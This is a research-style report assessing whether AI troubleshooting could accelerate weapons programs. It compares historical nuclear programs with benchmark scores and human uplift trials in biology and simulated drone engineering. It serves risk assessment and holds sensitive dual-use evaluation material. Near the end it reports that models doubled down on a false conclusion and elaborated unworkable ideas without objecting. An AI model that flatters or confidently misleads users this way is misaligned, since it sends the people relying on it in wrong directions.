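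A weak program may also be unable to tell good advice from bad. After the Second World War, Argentina's president, Juan Perón, gave the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter an island laboratory to develop nuclear fusion for energy, not weapons. Richter reported success and Perón announced it to the world, but Richter had misread his own experiment. Argentina had physicists who could have checked the claim, but Perón had lost their support by backing Richter. A government that relied on an AI model in the same way would be no better protected if the model gave a confident but wrong answer.

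*PCS* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, distinguishes foreign help with the product itself from help with the means of producing it, and treats a country's existing knowledge as a third factor. Khan's record is an imperfect guide to how much an AI adviser would help, because he sold Libya mainly equipment and an AI adviser would offer knowledge but no equipment.

Montgomery still expects AI to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, because programs would face the same difficulties in using it and governments could use it to find hidden plants. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a 2025 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, gives technology more weight. It argues that the spread of nuclear weapons will depend increasingly on whether technologies useful to weapons programs improve faster than those used to detect them.

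### What got South Africa and Pakistan through?

South Africa succeeded quickly because it had spent years training people. According to Physics Today, the country had scientists in the 1950s who understood the theory but had never built or run a nuclear program. It sent some of them to laboratories in Europe and the United States, mostly to learn peaceful nuclear work. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and at least one of them later led the South African Atomic Energy Board. The scientists came home and taught others, so the country gradually needed less training from abroad.

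Physics Today finds that in almost every successful program, the state sends its own people abroad early and almost never gives foreigners a significant part of the work. Dennis likewise considers the movement of skilled people even more important than training for passing on know-how.

The same approach failed in Yugoslavia. The country's leader, Josip Broz Tito, also sent young scientists to Western laboratories, but thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers later left for jobs in the West. Some of those who stayed in contact with the program worked against the bomb. When Tito ordered his scientists to build a bomb in 1974, too few of the right people remained, because those with the know-how did not want to do the work.

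Pakistan's program went much less smoothly than South Africa's. Khan gained his experience at a European enrichment company and took it home, but Pakistan's industry could not make everything he needed, so he built a network of foreign suppliers. The enrichment program competed with a separate plutonium program, which hurt both, and hardly anyone supervised Khan. But Pakistan's civilian and military governments kept paying for the work, and India's 1974 nuclear test gave them a strong reason to. This gave staff time to make mistakes and correct them.

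### Comparing the programs

The table gives the main published judgements on six nuclear programs, along with Hymans's figures for the programs' lengths. The entries for China and Yugoslavia rely mainly on Hymans, South Africa on Physics Today, and Pakistan on Montgomery. The entry for Iraq combines Hymans, Kampani and Braut-Hegghammer, and the entry for Libya draws on Braut-Hegghammer and the IAEA. A dash means these authors do not treat the factor as an important cause.

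| Program | Know-how | Materials and industry | Management | Politics | Outside disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, succeeded in 9 years | Skilled, committed scientists | Poor country, but it coped | Excellent under Nie | Mao's campaigns repeatedly endangered the work | Diplomatic isolation did not stop it |
| South Africa, succeeded in 5 years | Built up at home and by training abroad | Aimed to produce its own | Planned training over many years | — | — |
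| Pakistan, succeeded in 18 years | Foreign plans were incomplete | Weak industry, so it bought abroad | Rival programs and little supervision | Lasting support | Foreign suppliers left it exposed |
| Iraq, ended after 9 years | Able scientists, but too few technical staff | Weak industry and unreliable suppliers | Secretive and divided | Fear of Saddam and weak institutions | Gulf War ended it |
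| Libya, gave up after 33 years | Far too few trained people | Incomplete deliveries | Chaotic | Gaddafi had dismantled much of the state | Embargo and seized shipments |
| Yugoslavia, gave up after 13 years | Many trained people emigrated | — | Poor | Some leading scientists opposed the bomb | — |

The three programs that failed, in Iraq, Libya and Yugoslavia, all had bad management or political trouble, but so did the programs in China and Pakistan, which succeeded. All three failed programs were also short of know-how, though in Libya and Yugoslavia this was mainly a shortage of people. Only Iraq's program looks much like the struggling program discussed in the debate about AI, because it had trained staff facing a technical problem they could not solve.

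### Why fixing one fault may reveal another

Integration, or getting a program's stages to work together, is hard partly because faults in later stages often stay hidden until the earlier ones work. Libya could not learn how well it would run thousands of centrifuges while it was still trying to connect a few dozen. Stages that work separately may also fail together, because their teams made different assumptions or because a process that worked in one place does not work in another, as happened at Stepnogorsk.

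Montgomery points out that complicated technology makes mistakes easy to make and hard to diagnose. A large program is also difficult to change once it has organised its buildings, suppliers and staff around one approach. Even if someone can diagnose a problem quickly, the program may need years to fix it. Iran recognised that the centrifuge it had acquired through Khan was poor, but it could not test a machine based on a new design until 2009.

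Suppose a program has eight stages and an 80% chance of getting each one right in the time available. Its chance of completing all eight is about 17%. An adviser who made one stage certain to succeed would raise that to only 21%, while an adviser who improved the chance at every stage to 90% would bring it to 43%.

These figures are invented, and the stages of a real program are not independent, since a badly run program tends to do badly at all of them. But the figures illustrate why moderate help throughout a program, which an AI model could give, might matter a great deal even if a single good answer would matter little.

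The main objection to the claim about struggling programs is that they are held back by poor organisation rather than a lack of troubleshooting help. Advice helps a program build a bomb only if staff are free to report failures, managers can judge the advice, and workshops can carry it out. An AI model cannot make departments share their results or stop a ruler from starting a war.

The objection is strong, but AI troubleshooting could still have a serious effect. The Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons despite political conditions that were unfavourable according to Hymans's theory. Good organisation makes success faster and more likely, but some badly organised programs eventually succeed, and better troubleshooting could help them do so sooner.

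### How much of the record could AI have changed?

AI troubleshooting would probably have changed the outcome for few of the six nuclear weapons programs that have failed since 1970. South Korea stopped under American pressure, and Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007. Fuhrmann suggests that Brazil's need for a bomb faded as its security improved. Yugoslavia lost its scientists, and Libya had too few.

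In the remaining case, Iraq, scholars disagree about how close the program was to succeeding. Braut-Hegghammer thinks it would probably have succeeded in the mid-1990s. Hymans thinks it was nowhere near success, because after nearly ten years it had made only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. He suspects Saddam had given up on the program by 1990, because the regime made its leading nuclear staff stay inside their facilities as human shields during the Gulf War. Good advice would have mattered much more if Braut-Hegghammer is right.

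AI might have made more difference to programs that succeeded slowly. Pakistan might have finished in about 14 years instead of 18 if good advice had saved it the extra four years that its centrifuge design took and nothing else was holding it up. North Korea needed three years to get from a failed test to a successful one, and presumably spent part of that time working out what had gone wrong. Some faults caused much shorter delays. Physics Today reports that Iranian engineers once lost a number of centrifuges to a problem they could not at first explain, but found the cause by trial and error, probably within weeks.

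Judging by the nuclear record, it seems AI troubleshooting would more likely have helped some programs build a bomb months or years sooner than turned many failures into successes. That speedup could still be dangerous, because it would leave other governments less time for diplomacy, sanctions or a change of leadership to work.

The record may not be a fair sample, though. Outsiders know most about programs that were opened up by war, arrests or disarmament, such as those of Iraq, Aum Shinrikyo and Libya. A program that fixed its problems and stayed secret leaves little evidence of how it did so, so historians may underestimate how often troubleshooting decided the result. Hymans's list also leaves out states that only explored a weapons program, some of which may have stopped because the technical work looked too hard.

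Hindsight can also mislead, because quarrels and bad decisions look like the cause when a program fails, but people tend to overlook similar quarrels in programs that succeed. If Pakistan had abandoned its weapons program after ten years, scholars might now blame its feuding teams and lack of supervision.

Nuclear programs may also be a poor guide to other weapons programs. They need rare materials and large plants, which limit what advice alone can do. Iraq's chemical and biological programs got further than its nuclear program under the same ruler, and Aum made a nerve agent without state support. Where materials and equipment are easier to obtain, missing know-how probably accounts for more of the remaining difficulty. If so, judging by nuclear programs would underestimate what AI could change.

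## How well can AI find out why technical work has failed?

AI can shorten a weapons program's trial and error only if it is good at troubleshooting. Researchers have measured this mainly in biology, using written tests in which a model must explain why a laboratory procedure failed. The best models now outscore most experts on several of these tests, but they cover only some of what a person has to do when something fails in a real workshop.

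### Troubleshooting a loaf of bread

Suppose a baker's dough has barely risen after two hours. The yeast may be dead, the kitchen too cold, or the dough too salty. If the baker changed all three at once, they wouldn't know which change had mattered.

A test that gives different results for different causes is better. The baker stirs some of the yeast into warm water with a little sugar and waits ten minutes. If the mixture froths, the yeast is alive. The baker then makes the same dough again and leaves it somewhere warmer. If it rises, the kitchen was too cold. If it doesn't, the baker has fewer causes left to check.

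| Step | What an AI can do with text and pictures | What the baker has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the symptom | Look at a photograph and ask what else happened | Touch, smell and the temperature of the room |
| List possible causes | Most of the work | Facts about this kitchen, such as the age of the yeast |
| Choose a test that separates them | Most of the work | What the kitchen has the time and equipment to do |
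| Change something | Describe how to do it | Hands, ingredients and an oven |
| Check the result and repeat | Interpret the result and suggest what to try next | An honest record of what changed and what happened |

An AI can help most with the second and third steps, which draw on written general knowledge. It depends on the baker for the facts, so if the kitchen thermometer is wrong, its advice may be wrong too. The most useful evidence may also be in records no model has seen, such as the baker's notes on earlier loaves from the same oven. A weapons program would keep such records secret, so its staff would have to show them to the AI.

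Choosing tests well can save a lot of time. Checking ten equally likely causes one by one takes about five tests on average, while tests that each rule out half of the remaining causes would find the answer in three or four. If every test took a month, good advice would save about two months, but it would not shorten the tests themselves. Advice therefore helps less where a program has to build a new machine or wait for parts before it can try again.

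### What the written tests measure

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed with virologists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for one of the company's models, describes the test. Each of the 322 questions sets out a detailed laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, followed by four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. The questions deal with methods that could have harmful uses, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material.

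This scoring makes the test hard for everyone. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000. The scoring also makes differences between test-takers look larger. If every question had five statements, a person who judged 74% of the statements correctly would score about 22%, while a model that judged 89% correctly would score about 56%.

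The research organisation FutureHouse built ProtocolQA by putting serious errors into published laboratory procedures. Each question describes the disappointing result and asks how to fix the procedure. The original test was multiple-choice, but OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require short written answers. In a similar test, BioLP-bench, a model has to find and correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure.

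A model may have been trained on published procedures, so OpenAI asked scientists to write out procedures they had used themselves and to change any that came from publications. The scientists then described realistic mistakes and the failures that followed. The resulting test, TroubleshootingBench, has 156 questions about 52 procedures. OpenAI also uses 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Only people who have worked in the field or tried the procedure are meant to know the answers.

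Two newer tests come closer to ordinary laboratory work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar and Singhal, 2026) collects 149 changes that scientists made to published procedures during real experiments, and tests whether models can work out suitable changes for the same purposes. This resembles the problem at Stepnogorsk, where staff had to adapt a process to a new site. *LabCompiler* (2026) includes real mistakes from procedures written by student teams in an international competition. A model has to find and fix them without a list of possible answers and without damaging the parts that were right.

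### How models score against experts

In early 2025 the best model scored 43.8% on the VCT, while virologists answering questions in their own fields averaged 22.1%. The experts scored about the same on the questions without pictures (21.1%, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*), so the pictures do not explain their low scores. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the company's Claude models went from below the expert level to comfortably above it within a year.

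Scores have continued to rise, but more slowly. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than any human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for a model released that June. *Section 2*, a summary of part of a safety document from Anthropic, gives 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 55.8%. Different companies ran these tests in different ways, so a gap of two or three points between models means little.

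The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores on all four of OpenAI's troubleshooting tests. The model refused some questions because they looked dangerous, so OpenAI reports one score that counts refusals as wrong and another that counts them as right. For three of the tests, the expert mark is a score that about one expert in five would beat. For the Gryphon questions, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

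| Test | Expert mark | GPT-6 Astra, refusals wrong | GPT-6 Astra, refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Gryphon questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether the model passes the expert mark on the Gryphon questions depends on how refusals are scored. Excluding refusals, it got about 86% right, which suggests that its knowledge is above the mark. OpenAI thinks this test and TroubleshootingBench may have become too easy to show differences between new models.

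ProtocolQA is the exception: GPT-6 Astra falls short of the expert mark however one counts refusals. This is surprising because the procedures in ProtocolQA are published and those in TroubleshootingBench are not, so a model that relied mainly on memory would be expected to compare better with experts on ProtocolQA. One possible explanation is that experts easily spot the serious errors in ProtocolQA, which raises the mark the model has to reach. OpenAI also used different experts for each test, 19 for one and 12 for the other, and groups that small can differ by chance.

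Models could also be better at adapting procedures. Sivakumar and Singhal tested nine models on this, giving partial credit. Claude Opus 5 did best with 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Even the models' best of ten attempts fell well short of a full score.

Governments have run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reported that models had overtaken PhD-level scientists at troubleshooting laboratory work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) was less alarming, rating the risk from models' troubleshooting of biological procedures lower than the risk from their knowledge of hazardous biology.

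Companies do not always publish enough detail for outsiders to judge such results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports with a checklist of what they should disclose. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met only 11 of the 20 relevant criteria for ProtocolQA.

### Results from civilian laboratories

A successful experiment is better evidence than a test score because it shows that the advice works with real materials and equipment. Chan and colleagues review several examples. Junior researchers edited genes with the help of CRISPR-GPT, a system that plans such experiments. An OpenAI model wrote scripts for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA correctly in three trials. An earlier system, Coscientist, designed chemical reactions, ran them on automated equipment and used the results to improve them.

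BioMARS is the closest of these to troubleshooting. It combines language models with a two-armed robot and software that interprets images, so it could handle and observe cells, which a chatbot alone cannot do. It wrote procedures for growing cells, carried them out and detected errors as it worked, with results comparable to manual work. But growing cells is routine, so the system mostly had to notice departures from a known procedure and did not have to discover why a new process would not work.

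Newer models have done work that is less routine. The news site HLTH (2026) reported in June that, according to Anthropic, researchers using Claude Mythos 5 had sped up parts of drug discovery about tenfold. The model also did some of the troubleshooting on its own. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new models had designed three working electronic devices from scratch. The devices show that a model's design can work outside a simulation, but designing a device is a different task from finding out why someone else's has failed.

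SecureBio's scientists spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5 before its release. In one conversation, they described a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched a study the researchers had done but not published, so it could not have copied the answer from the paper. It also correctly interpreted two figures from that study. Choosing the next experiment and interpreting its results are two of the main steps in troubleshooting.

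The same scientists found that the model misread a published paper and, when they asked further questions, repeated and strengthened its false conclusion until someone pointed out the error. An expert could catch this, but a team already confused about its own results might spend months acting on it. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio concluded that the model gave experts meaningful help but that people still had to make up for its limited judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 similarly finds that the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.

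### Anthropic's tests on weapons engineering

Most of these results concern biology, but many of the failures in the Iraqi, Libyan and Aum Shinrikyo programs were in engineering. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests that are closer to engineering, although they involve conventional weapons and were run entirely in simulation.

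Models had to write flight software for a small simulated drone. After each test flight, the model received the kind of information an engineer would collect, revised its software and tried again, usually with a limit of 12 flights. Unlike the written tests, this covers the whole troubleshooting cycle except building and repairing hardware.

In one of the three tasks, the drone had to reach a vehicle. Anthropic ran 540 flights for each model across nine levels of difficulty. The totals were:

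| Model | Flights that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.7% |

These averages combine easy and hard versions, and results differed greatly between them. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 80% of flights in the easiest version, while no model succeeded reliably on the hardest ones. The other two tasks showed a similar pattern. Kimi K3 did much better on the simplest version of one of them, so its low total here does not mean that open-weight models are useless for such work.

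Part of the difference between models was in how they troubleshot. Claude Opus 5 changed about 9% of its code between flights, compared with 25% for Claude Mythos Preview, which more often rewrote large sections. Opus 5 also tested its changes separately before using a flight, so it could see more easily which change had made a difference.

Anthropic considers the results a minimum because the models worked without internet access or human help. A human team could correct some of the mistakes that held the weaker models back. But the simulation was also easier than a workshop in some ways, because feedback was immediate and relevant, and nobody had a reason to falsify it. Anthropic accepts that simulation cannot replace tests on real equipment, and did not measure uplift directly.

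### Why a good score may not carry over to a workshop

The author of a written test question knows the answer and includes the details needed to reach it. When real work fails, nobody knows which details matter, so people may leave out the important one. Aum's members disagreed about why their attacks had failed, and they could have given a chatbot all their evidence and still received several plausible answers.

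Multiple-choice questions also supply the list of possible causes, which is often the hardest part for someone who is stuck. Questions that need a written answer avoid this, but most still contain a planted mistake with a known fix. A real process may fail because it has several faults that hide one another, or because the idea behind it cannot work. The right advice for Iraq's scientists in 1987 may have been to abandon their chosen method, and a question about how to repair one step would not test whether a model could give that advice.

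An AI system built to analyse data may not be good at troubleshooting laboratory work. *Operon-S1* (2026) describes a biomedical research system that made diagnostic errors when its developers gave it laboratory procedures to troubleshoot, so they had to build a separate version for that task. They trained it on artificial procedures with four to six planted faults each, and included an explanation and a correction for every fault. A weapons program could not easily supply such examples from its own work, because it would not yet know the corrections.

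A wrong answer can also waste much more time in a workshop than on a test, where a question takes minutes and a mistake loses one mark. A wrong diagnosis may use up a month or a rare batch of material, and it can misdirect the staff's next several attempts. A model that is right 60% of the time could still be very useful if checking its advice takes an afternoon, but much less useful if checking it means rebuilding a plant.

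AI may do better in practice than these tests show. OpenAI treats its results as a lower limit on what a model might do with better prompting, more time or additional training. Most written tests allow only one answer, but a person troubleshooting can send new photographs, report the result of each change and ask the model to reconsider. Trained staff can also reject obviously wrong advice, which a model working alone cannot always do.

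Chan and colleagues recommend measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, because a model may be good at one and poor at another. Recovery from failure is the most relevant to a struggling program, and the written tests measure it least. Anthropic's simulations measure it, but only for software, where trying again takes almost no time or money.

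## Who gains more from AI help, novices or people with some skill?

To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people doing the same work with and without AI, because a model's test score measures only what the model can do alone. So far, novices have gained a lot from AI on computer-based tasks and much less in the laboratory. Trained people have saved time and written better plans, but nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of whether AI helps them in the laboratory, where a struggling program would need it most.

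### The largest laboratory trial

From June to August 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

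Over eight weeks, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks representing the work of making a virus. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

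On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result.

Finer measures were more favourable to AI. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

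Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical similar task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do a task without AI, the best estimate with AI would be about 28%, with an interval from 15% to 52%.

Biology experts and people with strong forecasting records had expected much more. In a separate survey, they predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes in a 2026 essay for METR, which evaluates AI models, that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

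The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, though. Because so few people succeeded, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

The trial also provides little evidence on whether existing skill makes AI more useful. Hong and colleagues checked this for the cell-growing task and found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more or less from AI. But hardly anyone in the trial had much experience, so the comparison was between beginners and near-beginners.

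Many participants did not use the models well. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although pictures can help a model diagnose a problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while confidence that it would have helped grew among those without it.

The trial left out some of the hardest work in a weapons program. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous process.

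### Lack of skill or bad advice?

Some people took the result as evidence that the need for tacit knowledge is a barrier to novices, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find the reason.

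One task began with choices participants could make entirely on a computer. By the original study's count, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials chose the right ones. Only 12 people went on to complete the task, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several materials, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% for all 56 people.

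The models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. It was still an obstacle, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The 41% who succeeded may overstate the success rate for novices in general, since people who chose well on the computer may also have been better at the practical work.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial could show more uplift. If the other 31 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 13 more would have completed the task, roughly doubling the total, but only another trial can show whether that would happen.

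### A small trial at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. Ten employees who had never done this kind of laboratory work attempted a common procedure that took three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

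On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. One person in each group then failed a final laboratory check, leaving three and two. These groups are far too small to show that AI helped. Staff also gave hints to anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

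The researchers' observations were the more useful part of the trial. In early runs, they used a version of ChatGPT with camera input and voice, which kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The text model they used in the final trial seemed to avoid this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed the work down.

An experienced technician would have immediately ignored the advice about the red button. A beginner could lose time looking for the button, or start to wonder whether this was the right machine.

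### Large gains on a computer

Novices did much better with AI on tasks that required no hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult questions and computer-based design tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants had no scientific background and switched between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific training and programming experience, and mostly did one task each.

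The study reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds, which makes it somewhat larger than the ratio of scores. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, a little more than threefold.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored about 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and had to rely on what they knew or could look up.

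AI made no clear difference in one long virology exercise, where the average score was 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the published paper behind the exercise. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the result. If their explanation is right, AI helps less when people already have the key document. Struggling programs have often had documents, as Libya and the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk did.

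The participants' written answers suggest how AI helped. With AI, participants corrected major errors more often, but did not do noticeably more research or explanation of their own. The researchers conclude that help with correcting errors may account for more of the improvement than help with finding information. This gives some support to the idea that AI is good at troubleshooting, although the errors were in answers to questions and not in a physical process.

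### What trained people have done with AI

In an early comparison published in January 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students written questions about how someone might create a biological threat. Everyone could use the internet, and some people in each group could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. None of the gains was statistically significant, so the experts' larger gain may have been due to chance. GPT-4 was much weaker than today's models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but few others have given the same work to both trained and less trained people.

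More recent evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, which tests its models with trained scientists before releasing them. In a trial it reported in April 2026, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons or defence expertise had 16 hours to write a full plan for recreating a difficult virus. Researchers had already published the method. Graders looked for 18 possible critical errors, each of which would make the whole procedure fail.

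| Who wrote the plan | Number of plans | Average critical errors, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than six others who had only the internet, scoring about 64% of the maximum, compared with 37%. But nobody produced a complete plan, and even the best one had two critical errors. The company stresses that even a perfect plan would be hard to carry out.

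The groups were small and worked under different conditions. People with Opus 4.5 had four days in which to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three, which may be why the older model seems to have done better than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview made about as few errors alone as it did with a biologist. It had extra tools when working alone, but the result does not support the idea that a trained user always gets more out of a model.

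Trained people may gain more in speed than in quality. In June 2026 Anthropic described an exercise in which six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Each worked with someone skilled at using AI, and each pair finished in 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

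Even at the low end of that range, two days of work replaced eight weeks. But no group worked without AI for comparison, and graders can easily misjudge how long the work would have taken. The exercise also produced only a plan, not a protected crop. Writing the plan is probably a small part of a real project, which mostly consists of building things and waiting for results.

Surprisingly, two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three pairs that had one. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had made up for the missing specialist knowledge. In September, Anthropic reported that the specialists did slightly better when it repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, though the graders could not reliably tell which plans the specialists had written. Each exercise had only five or six pairs, so one unusually good biologist could change the ranking.

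*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) argues that people should read safety evaluations like any other experiment, asking what was measured and which claims the measurement supports. Anthropic's trials measured the quality of written plans and how long they took to write. They support the claim that AI helps trained people to plan, but they did not test whether it helps anyone work out why a real process has failed. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, has urged the company to run larger trials with human participants and to involve outside organisations.

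### Knowing enough to spot bad advice

AI models give good and bad advice in the same confident tone, and trained people are better at telling the two apart. This is the main reason to expect trained people to gain more from AI help. Hong and colleagues suggest that it also explains why their novices gained so little from models that score well on tests.

In Anthropic's trials, users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. In chemistry, Mythos 5 gave more useful help to people with more expertise, though non-experts also did significantly better with it than with the internet alone.

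The counter-argument is that experts have less to gain. A person who knows nine of ten answers can learn only one from a model, and may waste time checking the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. They also found that models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so a user's judgement can make the result worse when the model is better than the user.

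An invented example shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose a project depends on five decisions. A novice would get each one right 10% of the time, an expert 80% and an AI model 70%. The novice follows the model. The expert compares the model's answer with their own and, whenever only one is right, can tell which.

| | Right on one decision | Right on all five |
|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 10% | 0.001% |
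| Novice following the AI | 70% | 17% |
| Expert alone | 80% | 33% |
| Expert choosing between both answers | 94% | 73% |

The novice gains more on a single decision (60 percentage points, against 14 for the expert), but the expert gains more on the whole project (41 points, against 17 for the novice). A test made up of separate questions will therefore tend to show novices gaining more, even if experts gain more on long projects where every step has to be right.

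The example favors the expert by assuming that they always pick the right answer when it is available and that their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A real expert may share the model's mistakes because both learned from the same publications. An expert who trusted the model completely would get all five decisions right 17% of the time, compared with 33% when working alone.

People trained in a neighbouring field may gain the most. Chan and colleagues suggest that such experts could use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. They know how research works and can check some of the advice, but they still have a lot to learn about the particular problem. Examples include the biologists who planned how to protect a crop without being specialists in plant disease, and Seiichi Endo, the virus researcher who led Aum Shinrikyo's work on bacteria.

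People also find it harder to spot errors outside their own field. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic said that it helped most where they knew least, but one warned that they might have missed its mistakes there. In a small 2025 experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, biologists with graduate training used AI to predict the effects of an unfamiliar kind of organism. They did slightly worse than those without AI, partly because false information from the models misled them, although the difference could have been due to chance.

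Bad advice is especially harmful to a team whose basic idea is wrong. Graders of the Mythos Preview trials found cases where a participant proposed something that could not work and the model developed the idea in detail without questioning it. Mythos 5 often noticed a flaw in a request but carried it out anyway. This may be improving, since some Anthropic scientists found that Mythos 5.1 did push back on weak ideas. However, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, did not improve on several of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses.

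For Iraq's nuclear scientists in 1987, a model that helped to refine their failing method might have cost them another year.

### Why trials with experts are hard to run

Trials with novices are already slow and expensive. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four new leading models during the trial. Righetti thinks finding people who can organise such trials is a bigger problem than money, and expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder.

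Experts are harder to study than novices, partly because they are busy and scarce. A researcher may find only 20 experts, where a novice trial would have 150 participants. Success is also harder to define. A novice trial can measure how many people complete a standard procedure, but most experts would complete it with or without AI, so the trial would show little difference. A task hard enough that some experts fail may have no agreed right answer, and if it resembles weapons work, it also needs much stricter supervision.

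In a small trial, differences between experts can also hide the effect of AI. Suppose four experts would take 10, 20, 30 and 40 days to solve a problem, and AI would save each of them a fifth of that time. If a random draw gives AI to the two slowest, they will take 24 and 32 days, an average of 28. The two without AI will average 15 days, so AI would appear to nearly double the time.

A crossover design, the kind of comparison critics of the focus on novices proposed, avoids this because everyone does two similar tasks, one with AI and one without. In the example, the four experts would take 10, 20, 30 and 40 days without AI and 8, 16, 24 and 32 with it, so each would show a saving of a fifth. Half the experts would start with AI and half without, so that practice on the first task does not favour either condition.

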